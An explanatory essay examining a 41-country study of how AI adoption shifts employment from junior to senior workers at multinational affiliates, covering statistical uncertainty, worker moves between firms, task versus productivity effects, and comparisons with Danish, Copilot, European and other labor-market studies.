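The junior share can be easier to estimate than the number of juniors or seniors because many events that change an affiliate's size, such as new contracts, closures and local booms, affect both groups. If an affiliate wins a large contract and hires 10% more juniors and 10% more seniors, its junior share stays the same. These events therefore add more noise to estimates of employment than to estimates of the share.

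With invented margins of error, the estimates might be 6.7% for seniors and −3% for juniors, each give or take 5 points. The true change in junior employment could then be anything from −8% to +2%. But if the same shocks cause most of the noise in both estimates, the 9.7-point difference between them could have a margin of error of only 3 points. A researcher could then be confident that junior employment had fallen relative to senior employment without knowing whether the number of juniors had fallen.

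The real margins may resemble these. The first row of the table implies that total employment grew by about 4%, and Chandar and Klein Teeselink call the evidence only suggestive, so the margin of error is probably close to 4 points or larger. The margin for junior employment is unlikely to be much smaller, because juniors are a smaller group. If so, a 3% fall in junior employment would be hard to distinguish from no change.

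Business Standard reports both the decline in junior employment and the overall growth as facts. Chandar and Klein Teeselink mention "junior employment losses" in the passage it quotes, so they evidently take the decline seriously, but in the abstract they claim only that the junior share fell.

### Which occupations grew

Senior employment shifted toward AI-exposed occupations. For juniors, the abstract reports only that the point estimates suggest a shift away from these occupations. A point estimate is the single figure a regression produces, without its margin of error. If the estimate were −1 point with a margin of error of 1.5 points, juniors might have moved slightly toward exposed occupations.

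If the point estimates are right, the total number of AI-exposed jobs can rise while the number held by juniors falls. For example, an affiliate might have 72 seniors and 28 juniors, with half of each group in exposed occupations such as accounting. After adopting AI, it would have 40 seniors in those occupations instead of 36, and 13 juniors instead of 14, for a total of 53 exposed jobs instead of 50. Someone who counted jobs only by occupation would see the increase but miss the decline in junior jobs.

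Chandar and Klein Teeselink describe this pattern by calling AI "labor saving for junior workers" and "labor expanding for seniors in exposed occupations", as quoted in Business Standard. The evidence is stronger for the claim about seniors than for the claim about juniors.

Business Standard also reports that employment in computer and mathematical roles, such as programmers and statisticians, rose by 0.8 percentage points at adopters, and that these roles became more senior too. Because the figure is in percentage points, it probably refers to these roles' share of the workforce. The percentage growth in these jobs would then depend on their starting share. If total employment grew by 4%, a rise from 10% to 10.8% of staff would mean about 12% more computer and mathematical jobs, while a rise from 30% to 30.8% would mean about 7% more.

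Some of this increase may come from how the study identifies adopters. A company that advertises for engineers to build AI tools counts as an adopter and, if it fills the jobs, employs more people in computer roles. At an affiliate with 200 employees, 20 of them in computer roles, hiring two AI engineers raises their share by 0.9 percentage points. That is more than the reported increase, and it could happen without AI changing anyone else's work.

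In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon identified adopters by their Copilot purchases, which don't depend on whether a firm hires AI engineers. They found no effect on the total number of technical employees after a year. Hiring slowed mainly in the junior technical jobs that involve the most coding, and demand shifted toward experienced workers and roles that combine some coding with broader design work. Both studies find that technical work became more senior, but only the 41-country study finds that it grew as a share of the workforce.

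### Differences between countries

According to Business Standard, the shift away from junior workers occurred in "numerous countries", but neither the article nor the paper's abstract gives the number. If AI had no effect anywhere, chance alone would produce a lower junior share in about 20 of the 41 countries, and in about one of them the fall would be statistically significant at the usual threshold. A shift in 35 countries would therefore be much stronger evidence of an effect than a shift in 22.

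Estimates for single countries are also much less precise than the average. If the affiliates were spread evenly across the 41 countries, each country's margin of error would be about six times as wide as the whole sample's, so a margin of 0.5 points would become 3.2 points. Even if the junior share fell by exactly 1.9 points everywhere, the estimates would show falls of 4 or 5 points in some countries and increases in others. A ranking of countries by estimated effect would mostly reflect chance.

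A pattern across all the countries is more informative than the result for any one of them, because chance errors in single countries partly cancel out. Chandar and Klein Teeselink found that junior losses were somewhat larger in richer and more digitized economies, though uneven coverage of junior workers in the employment records could account for some of the difference.

Such a pattern would also make economic sense. A company saves more by not hiring a junior in London than in São Paulo because the salary is higher, while an AI subscription may cost much the same in both cities. Affiliates also do different work in different countries. If a multinational keeps its designers in rich countries and its assembly lines in poorer ones, AI can do more of the junior work in the rich ones. A chatbot is also less useful to an affiliate that still keeps its records on paper.

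Comparing the 41 countries can't easily show which explanation is right, because rich countries tend to have high salaries, office jobs and digital records together. Comparing affiliates that do the same work, such as customer support centers, would at least remove differences in the type of work.

The reported pattern is about losses of junior jobs, so it may not hold for the junior share of employment. At an affiliate in a poorer country, that share could fall just as much because senior employment grew more.

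### A gap between firms isn't a change in total jobs

Even if AI caused the whole 6.7% difference in senior employment between the two groups of employers, it might not have increased the total number of senior jobs, because experienced people can move from one group to the other.

Suppose an adopter's affiliate and a control affiliate each have 1,000 seniors. The table shows three ways a gap of nearly 7% could open between them, assuming employers don't replace anyone who leaves.

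| Where the extra seniors came from | Adopter's affiliate | Control affiliate | Other employers | Gap | Senior jobs overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The control affiliate | +33 | −33 | 0 | 6.6 points | 0 |
| Other local employers | +67 | 0 | −67 | 6.7 points | 0 |
| People without a job | +67 | 0 | 0 | 6.7 points | +67 |

In the first case, just over 3% of the control affiliate's seniors change employers, and each move counts twice in the gap. A researcher might notice this from the drop in senior employment there.

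In the second case, the extra seniors come from employers outside the comparison, perhaps family firms with no foreign parent. This is harder to detect because the control affiliate looks normal. Only the third case adds 67 jobs to the economy.

The net effect on total employment depends on how many employers along the hiring chain refill the post they lose. If a family firm loses its finance manager to another employer and hires an unemployed one, total employment rises by one. If it instead promotes a junior and hires a graduate, the new job goes to the graduate, at a firm the study doesn't cover.

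Moves between employers are a more serious concern for seniors than for juniors because experience takes years to build. A country can gain experienced workers quickly only if unemployed people find jobs, experienced workers postpone retirement or immigrate, or firms promote juniors sooner. When most experienced people already have jobs, many of the adopters' extra seniors must have come from other employers or from promotions.

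The comparison can also understate the number of jobs AI creates. An affiliate that expands may buy more from local suppliers, and if those suppliers include control affiliates, those affiliates will hire too, narrowing the gap between the groups. It can miss job losses too. If companies everywhere stop hiring trainees because they expect AI to do the work, junior employment falls at both adopters' affiliates and control affiliates, and the gap does not reflect the decline.

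*Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of firms that replaced paid labor with AI, similarly cautions that its findings don't imply AI will replace labor across the economy. AI cost these firms 20 to 25 times less than the labor it replaced, but demand for people who deploy and maintain AI systems could grow faster than other work disappears.

### What has happened to employment overall

The economy-wide effect of adoption also depends on how many people adopters employ. If their affiliates account for 5% of a country's jobs and grow by 4%, total employment rises by at most 0.2%, even if none of the new hires came from other employers. An increase that small would be hard to see in monthly employment statistics.

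In Denmark, Bonin and colleagues similarly found that employment at firms that adopted AI early fell well below its earlier trend, but the shrinking firms had too few workers for the effect to appear in economy-wide employment. Employment did fall in AI-exposed industries, though they attribute only about a quarter of that fall to adoption.

Broader data so far show little change in total employment but losses for young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread job displacement in the United States, despite the growing gap for young workers in exposed occupations. *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), which introduces an indicator from Germany's ifo Institute, reports stable employment overall but falling employment among career starters in highly exposed occupations.

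These findings are compatible with the 41-country results but can't confirm them. Economy-wide data have an advantage over a comparison of firms, because a move between employers doesn't show up as a new job. But stable total employment could mean either that AI had no effect or that gains and losses canceled out.

### How to trace the moves

To find out where adopters' extra seniors came from, a researcher needs records that follow each person from one employer to the next. She could then check whether each person who started a senior job at an adopter's affiliate came from a control affiliate, another local employer or abroad. She would also need the number of such moves before adoption for comparison, because experienced people often change employers anyway.

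*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) uses online profiles to trace AI workers moving between firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if it had at least one AI-related position between 2010 and 2022, which gives 10,722 adopters and 12,874 non-adopters. The average adopter received 1.65 former AI workers a year, compared with 0.01 at the average non-adopter. Adopters were about sixteen times as large, so the difference per employee was closer to tenfold.

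The study counts a move only if the person's previous job was AI-related, and any firm with an AI-related job is by definition an adopter. The moves therefore began at adopters, and nearly all ended at adopters too, so they don't show that adopters took staff from non-adopters. Most of the period covered was also before ChatGPT's release. To explain the 6.7%, a researcher would have to follow accountants, managers and other experienced staff, whether or not they had worked with AI.

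Profiles are less useful for identifying people who had no job, because a gap between two listed positions may mean unemployment, study or an omitted job. A register like the Danish one would be better, because it would show whether a new senior employee had been earning a salary elsewhere in Denmark the month before, and whether the previous employer then hired someone else. It would not show what new arrivals had been doing before they moved to Denmark.

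Another approach is to compare whole cities. If adopters' affiliates in São Paulo only hire experienced people from other firms there, those moves don't change the city's total, so senior employment should grow no faster than in a similar city with fewer adopters. Faster growth would be evidence of new senior jobs, unless the extra workers came from jobs in other cities.

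## How does the study separate productivity gains from changes in tasks?

A company that adopts AI may want more senior staff because it is winning more business, or because AI has left seniors with more to do. Chandar and Klein Teeselink use a model to separate the two. According to the abstract of *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, the change in demand for each type of worker combines a productivity effect, which is the same across the firm, and a change in task content, the set of tasks those workers do.

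Suppose an insurer's affiliate has juniors who read incoming claims and seniors who settle the disputed ones. AI starts reading the claims, so the affiliate needs fewer juniors. It also asks seniors to check the AI's decisions, which raises the demand for seniors. Both the lost reading work and the new checking work are changes in task content. The affiliate's costs also fall, so it charges less, wins customers and needs more people of both types. This extra hiring is the productivity effect.

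The abstract does not include equations, the assumption that separates the two effects, the values for how easily one type of worker can replace another, or the size of the productivity gain. The equations below are a simplified version of this kind of model, not the paper's own.

### Where the idea comes from

The term "task content" belongs to research that treats production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) used it for the way an economy divides tasks between labor and capital, which includes machines and software. Automation moves tasks from people to capital, which they call the displacement effect. New tasks that people do better than machines shift the division back toward labor, which they call the reinstatement effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo built on earlier models, including those of Zeira (1998) and Autor,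 Levy and Murnane (2003).

In their framework, automation always lowers the labor share, the part of a firm's or industry's value added that goes to workers. (Value added is sales minus the cost of materials and services bought from others.) But it can still raise the total amount paid to workers, because:

total pay = value added × labor share

Suppose a firm has value added of $10 million and a labor share of 60%, so it pays its workers $6 million. Automation lowers the labor share to 55%. If value added grows to $10.5 million, total pay falls to about $5.8 million. If it grows to $12 million, total pay rises to $6.6 million. Value added has to grow by about 9% for total pay to return to $6 million.

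Acemoglu and Restrepo used American industry data to infer how task content had changed. They concluded that employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement weakened and productivity grew more slowly.

Chandar and Klein Teeselink make a similar distinction for individual firms and for separate types of worker. This is harder with their data because job postings and employment records, the only data they mention in the abstract, don't include value added or total pay, so the labor share can't be calculated from them.

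### Two results and three unknowns

In the simplified model, the change in employment for each type of worker is:

change in employment = shared effect + task effect

The productivity effect is the same for everyone at the firm. If we treat the changes that Business Standard reports as exact differences from control affiliates, then 6.7 = productivity effect + seniors' task effect, and −3 = productivity effect + juniors' task effect. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the productivity effect and shows that the task effect is 9.7 points higher for seniors than for juniors. But the two equations contain three unknowns, so many combinations of values fit them equally well.

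| Shared effect | Seniors' task effect | Juniors' task effect | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | +9.7 | 0 | AI left juniors' tasks alone, but the firm needed fewer people overall |
| 0 | +6.7 | −3.0 | Only tasks changed |
| +2.0 | +4.7 | −5.0 | The firm expanded a little, which hid part of the juniors' loss |
| +6.7 | 0 | −9.7 | Seniors gained only because the firm expanded |

More detailed data on workers wouldn't solve this by itself. With ten types of worker there would be ten equations and eleven unknowns.

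The table does show that if adopting AI increased the firm's overall demand for workers, even slightly, then changes in tasks eliminated more junior jobs than the 3% fall in their number suggests, because the expansion replaced some of the lost jobs.

### Ways to settle the split

To separate the shared effect from the task effects, a researcher also needs to know, most simply, how employment changed in a group whose tasks AI leaves unchanged, plausibly cleaners. If the number of cleaners at adopters' affiliates grew by 1% relative to control affiliates, the shared effect would be 1 percentage point, and the task effects would be +5.7 points for seniors and −4 points for juniors.

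This works only if the firm's need for cleaners grows in line with its need for everyone else. An office that hires more accountants may still have the same floors to clean. If the need for cleaners grows half as fast, the true shared effect is 2, which gives the third row of the table. The researcher would also still need the instrument to show that AI caused the expansion.

Using several unaffected groups would help test the assumption. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the seniors and half of the juniors work in AI-exposed occupations, and that employment changes like this:

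| | AI-exposed occupations | Other occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Seniors | +9.4% | +4% |
| Juniors | −5% | −1% |

These figures average +6.7% and −3%. If AI left tasks in the other occupations unchanged, the shared effect would be 4 based on the seniors there but −1 based on the juniors. It can't be both, so AI must have changed the work of at least one of those groups, or something else must have affected them differently.

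Another option is to make an assumption about the workforce as a whole. If 28% of the staff are juniors, the reported changes imply that total employment grew by about 4%. If AI only moved work from juniors to seniors, the task effects would cancel out across the workforce, and the shared effect would equal the 4% growth. If people on balance lost tasks to AI, the shared effect would have to be larger than 4% to make up for those losses.

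Each of these assumptions would give a definite answer, but the answers can be quite different for the same headcounts, so it matters a lot which assumption Chandar and Klein Teeselink chose.

### "Labor saving" and "labor expanding"

Chandar and Klein Teeselink describe AI as "labor saving" for juniors and "labor expanding" for seniors in exposed occupations. Neither the abstract nor the Business Standard article defines these terms. In a model like this, they most naturally mean that AI has a negative task effect on juniors and a positive one on those seniors. To produce the same output, a firm would then want fewer juniors and more seniors in jobs such as accounting or programming.

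On this reading, the labels depend on more than whether a group's employment rose or fell. If the shared effect were 8, the average task effect for seniors would be −1.3, so AI would be labor saving for them too, even though the firm employed 6.7% more of them. A fast-growing firm could likewise add juniors while AI was labor saving for them.

AI can save labor without doing a whole task itself. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's framework, AI can displace juniors from tasks, or it can leave them their tasks but make them productive enough that the firm needs fewer of them. A law firm might have AI summarize its contracts, or it might give AI to a trainee, who can then summarize forty a week instead of twenty. Either way, the firm needs fewer trainees unless it has more contracts to summarize.

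In experiments, novices tend to gain the most from generative AI on individual tasks. Yet in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon found that firms using Copilot hired fewer juniors for jobs that mostly involve coding. Separating productivity gains from changes in tasks helps explain how both can be true, since higher productivity makes a worker more valuable to a firm only if it has enough work for them to do.

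AI may create more work for senior workers as well as speed up what they already do. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) tracks 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. AI agents raised coding productivity, but code review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. If experienced engineers do most of the reviewing, agents could increase demand for them while reducing demand for people who write routine code.

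The claim about seniors applies only to those "in exposed occupations." Comparing them with other seniors at the same firm removes the effect that both groups share. The abstract reports that senior employment shifted toward exposed occupations, which is fairly good evidence that AI changed tasks in favor of the exposed seniors relative to the others. To call AI labor expanding for them in absolute terms, Chandar and Klein Teeselink also need to know the shared effect.

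### Why the productivity gain is only "suggestive"

Chandar and Klein Teeselink report "suggestive evidence of modest productivity gains" from AI adoption. They infer these gains from the model rather than measuring the affiliates' output directly.

Even if we knew the shared effect, we would need further assumptions to turn it into a productivity gain, because it measures demand for workers. In a common version of the model, where AI lowers costs by taking over tasks, pay stays the same and the firm passes all its savings on to customers, the relationship is:

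shared effect = (elasticity of demand − elasticity of substitution) × percentage fall in unit cost

If the elasticity of demand is 3, a product that becomes 1% cheaper sells about 3% more, so the firm needs more workers to make it. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily a firm replaces one input with another when their relative cost changes. If it is 2 and juniors' pay rises 1% relative to seniors', the firm employs about 2% fewer juniors per senior. The formula subtracts the elasticity of substitution because production has become cheaper while pay has not, so the firm uses fewer people for each unit it makes.

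Suppose the shared effect is 2% and the elasticity of demand is 3. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, unit costs must have fallen by 0.8%. If it is 2, the same employment figures imply a 2% fall. When the elasticities of demand and substitution are equal, the shared effect is zero however much AI lowers costs, so the productivity gain can't be estimated from headcounts. A useful robustness check would repeat the calculation over a range of values for both elasticities.

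Chandar and Klein Teeselink have only suggestive evidence that total employment grew, so a productivity figure that depends on that growth is probably at least as uncertain.

A modest gain is plausible, though. In *Firm Data on AI*, nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected productivity at their firm over the previous three years, and on average they expected AI to raise it by 1.4% over the next three. A large gain on one task can also become a small one for the firm. Chen and Stratton found that coding tools made engineers more productive at coding, but those gains did not fully carry over to software output or employment.

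### What output, prices and pay would add

Data on output would give the most direct measure of productivity. The executives in the survey expected AI to raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%, which implies a rise of about 1.5% in output per worker, close to the 1.4% they predicted for productivity. A researcher who had only the headcounts couldn't distinguish these firms from ones that cut employment by 0.7% because they were losing customers and producing 0.7% less.

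Most company accounts report sales in money rather than the quantity produced, so price changes also affect the figures. If an affiliate's sales stay at $10 million while its prices fall by 5%, it is producing about 5% more. This is a particular problem for foreign affiliates, because many provide services to their own parent company. A software center in Kraków may have no outside customers, and head office may set the price of its work partly for tax reasons.

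Data on pay would show whether headcounts understate the change in demand. If adopters compete for a limited number of experienced workers, some of their extra demand will appear as higher salaries instead of more employees. Suppose seniors' pay relative to juniors' rose by 2% more at adopters' affiliates than at control affiliates, and the elasticity of substitution is 1.5. The gap between the two task effects would then be 12.7 points (9.7 + 1.5 × 2). So even the 9.7-point gap, which doesn't depend on the shared effect, is correct only if relative pay did not change.

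The American evidence on pay is mixed. In the November 2025 version of their payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had adjusted mainly by changing employment rather than pay, which suggests that the correction for pay would be small. But research by Mireia Giné, José Azar and Javier Sanz-Espín, summarized by the business school IESE (2025), found that wages are falling in the most AI-exposed industries, especially for junior employees. A decline that affects adopters and other employers equally wouldn't change the comparison between affiliates. If junior pay fell further at adopters, however, the 3% fall in junior employment would understate the fall in their demand for junior workers, since some workers would have kept their jobs only because of the lower pay.

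## Do studies that observe AI use more directly find the same?

Chandar and Klein Teeselink infer from job advertisements which companies use AI. Other researchers have asked firms or workers, or looked up who bought AI software. Their results mostly match the 41-country study's finding that large adopters haven't shrunk, but give little support to its finding that senior employment grew.

Four projects make useful comparisons. Bonin and colleagues, at Denmark's central bank, linked the official survey of firms' technology use to monthly wage records. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers about AI chatbots in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), which they later revised and retitled *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). Raymond and Dillon used GitHub's license records. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues studied European firms in *AI adoption, productivity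 and employment* (2026), using similar American firms to predict which European firms would adopt AI.

| Study | Evidence of AI use | Comparison | Sample and period | Result for adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* | Job advertisements | Foreign affiliates of adopters and of other companies | 41 countries, January 2021 to March 2026 | Seniors +6.7%, juniors −3% |
| Bonin and colleagues | Official survey of firms | Firms that first used AI in 2023 and firms that used none, each against its own earlier trend | Danish firms, 2021 to late 2025 | Employment 11% below trend |
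| Humlum and Vestergaard | Survey of workers | Workplaces that encourage chatbot use and workplaces that don't | 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces, outcomes to December 2024 | No detectable change in hours or early-career share |
| Raymond and Dillon | Copilot licenses | Firms with earlier and later contract reviews | 5,414 multinationals, January 2021 to June 2025 | Quarterly technical hiring −29%, technical headcount unchanged |
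| Aldasoro and colleagues | Survey of firms | EU firms whose American peers adopted AI at different rates | More than 12,000 firms in the EU and US | Productivity +4%, no fall in employment |

### Small firms and large ones

The Danish central bank's 11% figure is measured against each firm's own growth path in 2021 and 2022, so it doesn't necessarily mean that firms shrank. A firm with 100 employees that had been growing by 5% a year would have reached about 115 by late 2025. If it ended up 11% below that, it would have about 102.

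The whole shortfall came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time equivalent staff (a measure that counts two half-time employees as one). They ended up about 15% below their paths, while larger adopters stayed on theirs. Among the smaller firms, the fastest-growing adopters did as well as the fastest-growing non-adopters, and the gap opened among firms with middling or weak growth.

So the 11% doesn't contradict the 41-country study, because it describes a different population. A multinational's Danish affiliate may have only 60 employees, but it belongs to a large company. The larger Danish adopters are a closer match, and their steady headcount is compatible with the modest growth that Chandar and Klein Teeselink tentatively report. The European result is also compatible with that growth, since Aldasoro and colleagues found higher productivity at adopters and no harm to total employment.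 However, employment could shift from juniors to seniors without changing that total.

The two studies seem to disagree about occupations. Large Danish adopters moved employment out of AI-exposed occupations and into others. At the affiliates in the 41-country study, senior employment moved toward exposed occupations, and Business Standard reports that computer and mathematical roles grew at adopters. Both findings could be true if juniors left exposed work in Denmark faster than seniors entered it, but the growth in computer roles suggests a net move into exposed work.

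The Danish estimate has its own weakness. It projects a trend from two years of data almost three years ahead, and those two years included the recovery from the pandemic. If adopters had been growing unusually fast in 2021 and 2022, they would have fallen below the projected path even without AI, and the gap would have widened steadily, as the actual gap did. Adopters and non-adopters both followed their trends closely before 2023, but this does little to rule out the problem, because the method fits each firm's trend to those same years.

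Some evidence goes against this explanation. Large adopters show no such gap, and adopters' employment fell 25% below trend in AI-exposed occupations but only 7% below in others. But programming and similar jobs also had an unusually strong boom. Bonin and colleagues don't claim a causal effect. They think a firm's AI use and its hiring probably both follow from a wider strategy.

The estimate has also changed with the method. In their June slides, *Prompting Change* (2026), the three economists put the shortfall at about 8% after two years, compared with 6% in the September paper. It rose to about 14% when they reweighted the non-adopters to resemble adopters more closely. They also found a similar decline when they gave more weight to firms with more employees. That is a little surprising, because the decline should have become much smaller if large adopters really stayed on trend.

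### Two Danish studies with different answers

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed people in 11 occupations, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers, and linked their answers to official records. The 2025 version of their paper tracked earnings and hours until June 2024 and ruled out average effects on chatbot users of more than 1%. The 2026 revision added six months of data and reached the same conclusion, though it could rule out only effects of more than 2%.

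The revision also reports that about 43% of employers encouraged their staff to use chatbots. Total hours at these workplaces changed by no more than 2% relative to others, and the share of early-career workers by no more than a third of a percentage point.

Early-career employment did fall in several of the 11 occupations. Overall, the early-career share dropped from roughly 8% by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that even if every workplace that encouraged AI use had the largest fall their estimates allow, adoption would explain only 0.14 points of the drop. They suggest that the wider economy, or firms freezing hiring in anticipation of AI, may account for the rest.

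This finding is hard to reconcile with the central bank's study. Two years after ChatGPT's release, one study finds adopters 6% below trend, while the other rules out a change of more than 2%. Both use the same Danish employment register, so neither the country nor the date can explain the difference.

The studies define adopters differently, which probably explains some of the difference in their results. Bonin and colleagues compared firms that had started using AI in 2023, when only 15% of surveyed firms used it, with firms that reported no use. Humlum and Vestergaard's adopters include any workplace that encouraged chatbot use by late 2024, and some of those may have only just started. In their comparison group, where employers had taken no initiative, 41% of workers had still used a chatbot at work. Firm size may also matter, because an average over workplaces of all sizes can hide a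 decline at small firms.

Much of this use was light. Where the employer did nothing, 7% of workers used chatbots daily, compared with 18% where the employer encouraged it but provided no tools or training. If only daily use affects hiring, the comparison measures the effect of that 11-percentage-point difference. An effect of up to a third of a point would then be consistent with a fall of up to about 3 points in the early-career share at a workplace that went from no daily users to all daily users (0.33 ÷ 0.11). Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) describe a similar pattern among American workers in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*. They call adoption "widespread but shallow" because in most occupations that use generative AI, fewer than half of workers have adopted it.

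Light use can't be the whole explanation, though. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no detectable change in employment or early-career jobs at workplaces where employers encouraged chatbot use, bought a company version and trained their staff. At those workplaces, 28% of workers used chatbots daily.

Humlum and Vestergaard's result conflicts with the 41-country study, at least for the period up to the end of 2024. If juniors made up about 28% of staff at the affiliates, a fall of 1.9 points is about 7% of the junior share. The same proportional fall from a Danish early-career share of 8% would be about 0.5 points, more than Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates allow. However, the Danish "early-career" group isn't the same as the "junior" group in the 41-country study, whose data run for another 15 months, during which AI improved considerably.

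The two studies may also cover different kinds of adopters. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that job postings reveal much about the use of general tools such as chatbots. A company that advertises jobs working with AI may be changing its operations far more than one that tells its staff to try ChatGPT.

Some chatbot users at the Danish workplaces took on new tasks, and about 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance. In Chandar and Klein Teeselink's model, similar extra checking could raise demand for senior workers, but the Danish employers seem to have handled the extra work without hiring more people.

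### Hiring can fall while headcount rises

Raymond and Dillon's study is the closest in design to the 41-country study, since it also covers multinationals and uses an instrumental variable. Its headline estimate is a 29% fall in quarterly technical hiring, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. The estimated 7.6% fall in monthly hiring after a contract review is more precise, and its interval narrowly excludes zero.

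The finding that technical headcount didn't change also needs care, because the margin of error was larger than the drop that the fall in hiring would predict. The average firm had 823 technical employees and hired about 18 a month, so hiring 7.6% fewer would mean about 16 fewer people over a year, or 2% of the technical staff. The measured change in headcount was −1.6%, close to that prediction, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

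The range is from a fall of roughly 23% to a rise of 10% when scaled up to the firms that adopted AI because of a review. So the study can't rule out most of the growth in computer jobs that the 41-country figures imply.

Raymond and Dillon also show that AI can appear to destroy jobs or create them, depending on which outcome is measured. Without using the contract reviews, they compared firms that eventually bought Copilot with firms that never did, before and after ChatGPT's release. Technical hiring at the eventual adopters was 10.1% lower afterward, while their technical headcount was 6.7% higher. (The 6.7% figure matches the one for senior employment in the 41-country study only by coincidence.)

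Neither would be right, because the eventual adopters had hired heavily in 2021 and slowed down during 2022, before Copilot for businesses existed. Their later hiring looked low compared with the boom, and their headcount looked high because most of the people they had hired were still there.

This is a serious concern for the 41-country study, which also starts in January 2021, covers multinationals and measures headcount. A hiring boom could make senior employment grow and junior employment fall slightly, as in the study, without any effect from AI. Suppose an affiliate hires 20 extra juniors in 2021, promotes them all by 2024 and then returns to its usual rate of junior hiring. It ends up with 20 more seniors and the same number of juniors. If it instead cuts junior hiring slightly below the usual rate, it also ends up with fewer juniors.

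An instrument unrelated to how companies hired in 2021 would remove this problem, but the parent's own adoption of AI may be related to that hiring. One check would be to exclude everyone who joined in 2021 or 2022 and see whether senior employment still grew.

### The work matters as well as the rank

Copilot helps with code, so its effect should depend on how much coding a job involves. Raymond and Dillon measured this by having an AI model score job descriptions for positions that began before Copilot's launch. Coding made up 47% of the work described for software engineers, but only 5% for design engineers, who mostly work on hardware and products.

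At the firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced ones didn't change. But across all eight technical roles, junior hiring didn't fall significantly more than experienced hiring, and in the four roles with the least coding, the estimates for juniors were positive but imprecise. So being junior didn't by itself put a job at risk. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into the four roles with the most coding, and Raymond and Dillon estimate that adoption lowered this to 52%.

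Both this study and the 41-country one find a shift toward experience in technical work. But at Raymond and Dillon's firms, the shift came from hiring fewer juniors rather than more seniors, which is closer to what Hosseini and Lichtinger found at American firms. The firms hired about 13% fewer experienced engineers from outside, while the number of positions they filled internally stayed the same. They also became choosier, and their new experienced engineers had about 1.3 more years of potential experience and were more likely to have a master's degree or doctorate.

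This is the most direct challenge to the claim that AI adoption increases senior employment, because the employers are so similar. If adopters had wanted many more experienced software engineers, we would expect them to have hired or promoted more. The growth in senior employment could still have come from other jobs. A coding assistant gives a bank no reason to hire more senior accountants, whereas a general AI system might. Raymond and Dillon also measured effects only about a year after a review, and their data end in June 2025.

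The kind of AI also changed. During their study, Copilot mainly suggested code and answered questions about it. AI agents, which carry out longer tasks with less supervision, became common later. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) scores American firms by their exposure to the growing use of agents, and finds that job postings then grew more slowly at more exposed firms. It measures exposure rather than observed use, but if agents reduce hiring more than chatbots do, a study that ends in 2024 would miss most of the effect.

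The same study found little decline in postings that expect workers to use AI tools. This can distort estimates that measure adoption by the percentage of a firm's postings that mention AI. If a firm advertises 100 jobs and 5 mention AI, the figure is 5%. If it then cuts the other advertisements from 95 to 45, the figure doubles to 10%, although the firm is advertising no more AI work. Shrinking firms would look as if they had adopted more AI, and AI would look worse for employment than it is.

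### Studies that find no distinct fall in junior hiring

Several recent studies doubt that AI has hurt juniors in particular. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, review this work and describe the evidence as contested. The studies they cite ask different questions:

- Ando, Kirti and colleagues, in an International Monetary Fund paper from October 2026, used online job postings from 110 economies. Postings fell in more AI-exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones after ChatGPT's release, but the fall was not significantly larger for junior vacancies than for senior ones.
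- Fairlie and Wu, in a September 2026 paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American college graduates.
- Arntz and colleagues studied Germans aged 20 to 29. After they accounted for remote work and the recession, the link between AI exposure and lower employment was still negative but no longer statistically significant. They consider the recession the main cause of young people's difficulties.

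Rost and Stephany also cite the OECD's *Employment Outlook 2026* and Lambert and Schindler's work on remote jobs among the studies that find no distinct deterioration for juniors.

None of these results directly contradicts the 41-country study, because they compare occupations or age groups rather than companies that use AI with companies that don't. A graduate who joins a local firm after failing to get a job at a multinational isn't unemployed, so Fairlie and Wu's measure wouldn't show the change. The IMF paper is the most relevant, since it covers many countries and separates junior from senior vacancies. If the pattern at adopters' affiliates were typical of employers in general, senior vacancies in exposed occupations should have held up better than junior ones. The IMF paper found no significant difference, which suggests that the pattern isn't general or is too small to detect in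 job postings.

Rost and Stephany also surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy in mid-2026. Most expected AI to have no effect on their hiring over the next two years. Among the rest, the expected direction was mostly down, for experienced workers as well as beginners:

| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Entry-level workers | Experienced workers |
|---|---|---|
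| Decrease | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| Increase | 5.5% | 10.1% |

The managers thus expected a relative shift toward experience. This fits a falling junior share, but not the growth in senior jobs that drove the fall in the 41-country study. These are percentages of firms rather than jobs, so a few large expansions could outweigh many small cuts. However, large firms were the most likely to expect cuts.

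The survey included an experiment that supports Raymond and Dillon's point about the work itself. Rost and Stephany asked managers to imagine a lasting need for more staff. They randomly assigned the managers to read about entry-level tasks that were either routine, such as maintaining data, or required judgment, such as handling complicated customer enquiries. On a five-point scale, managers' willingness to use AI instead of hiring a beginner was 0.54 points lower for the tasks that required judgment than for the routine ones.
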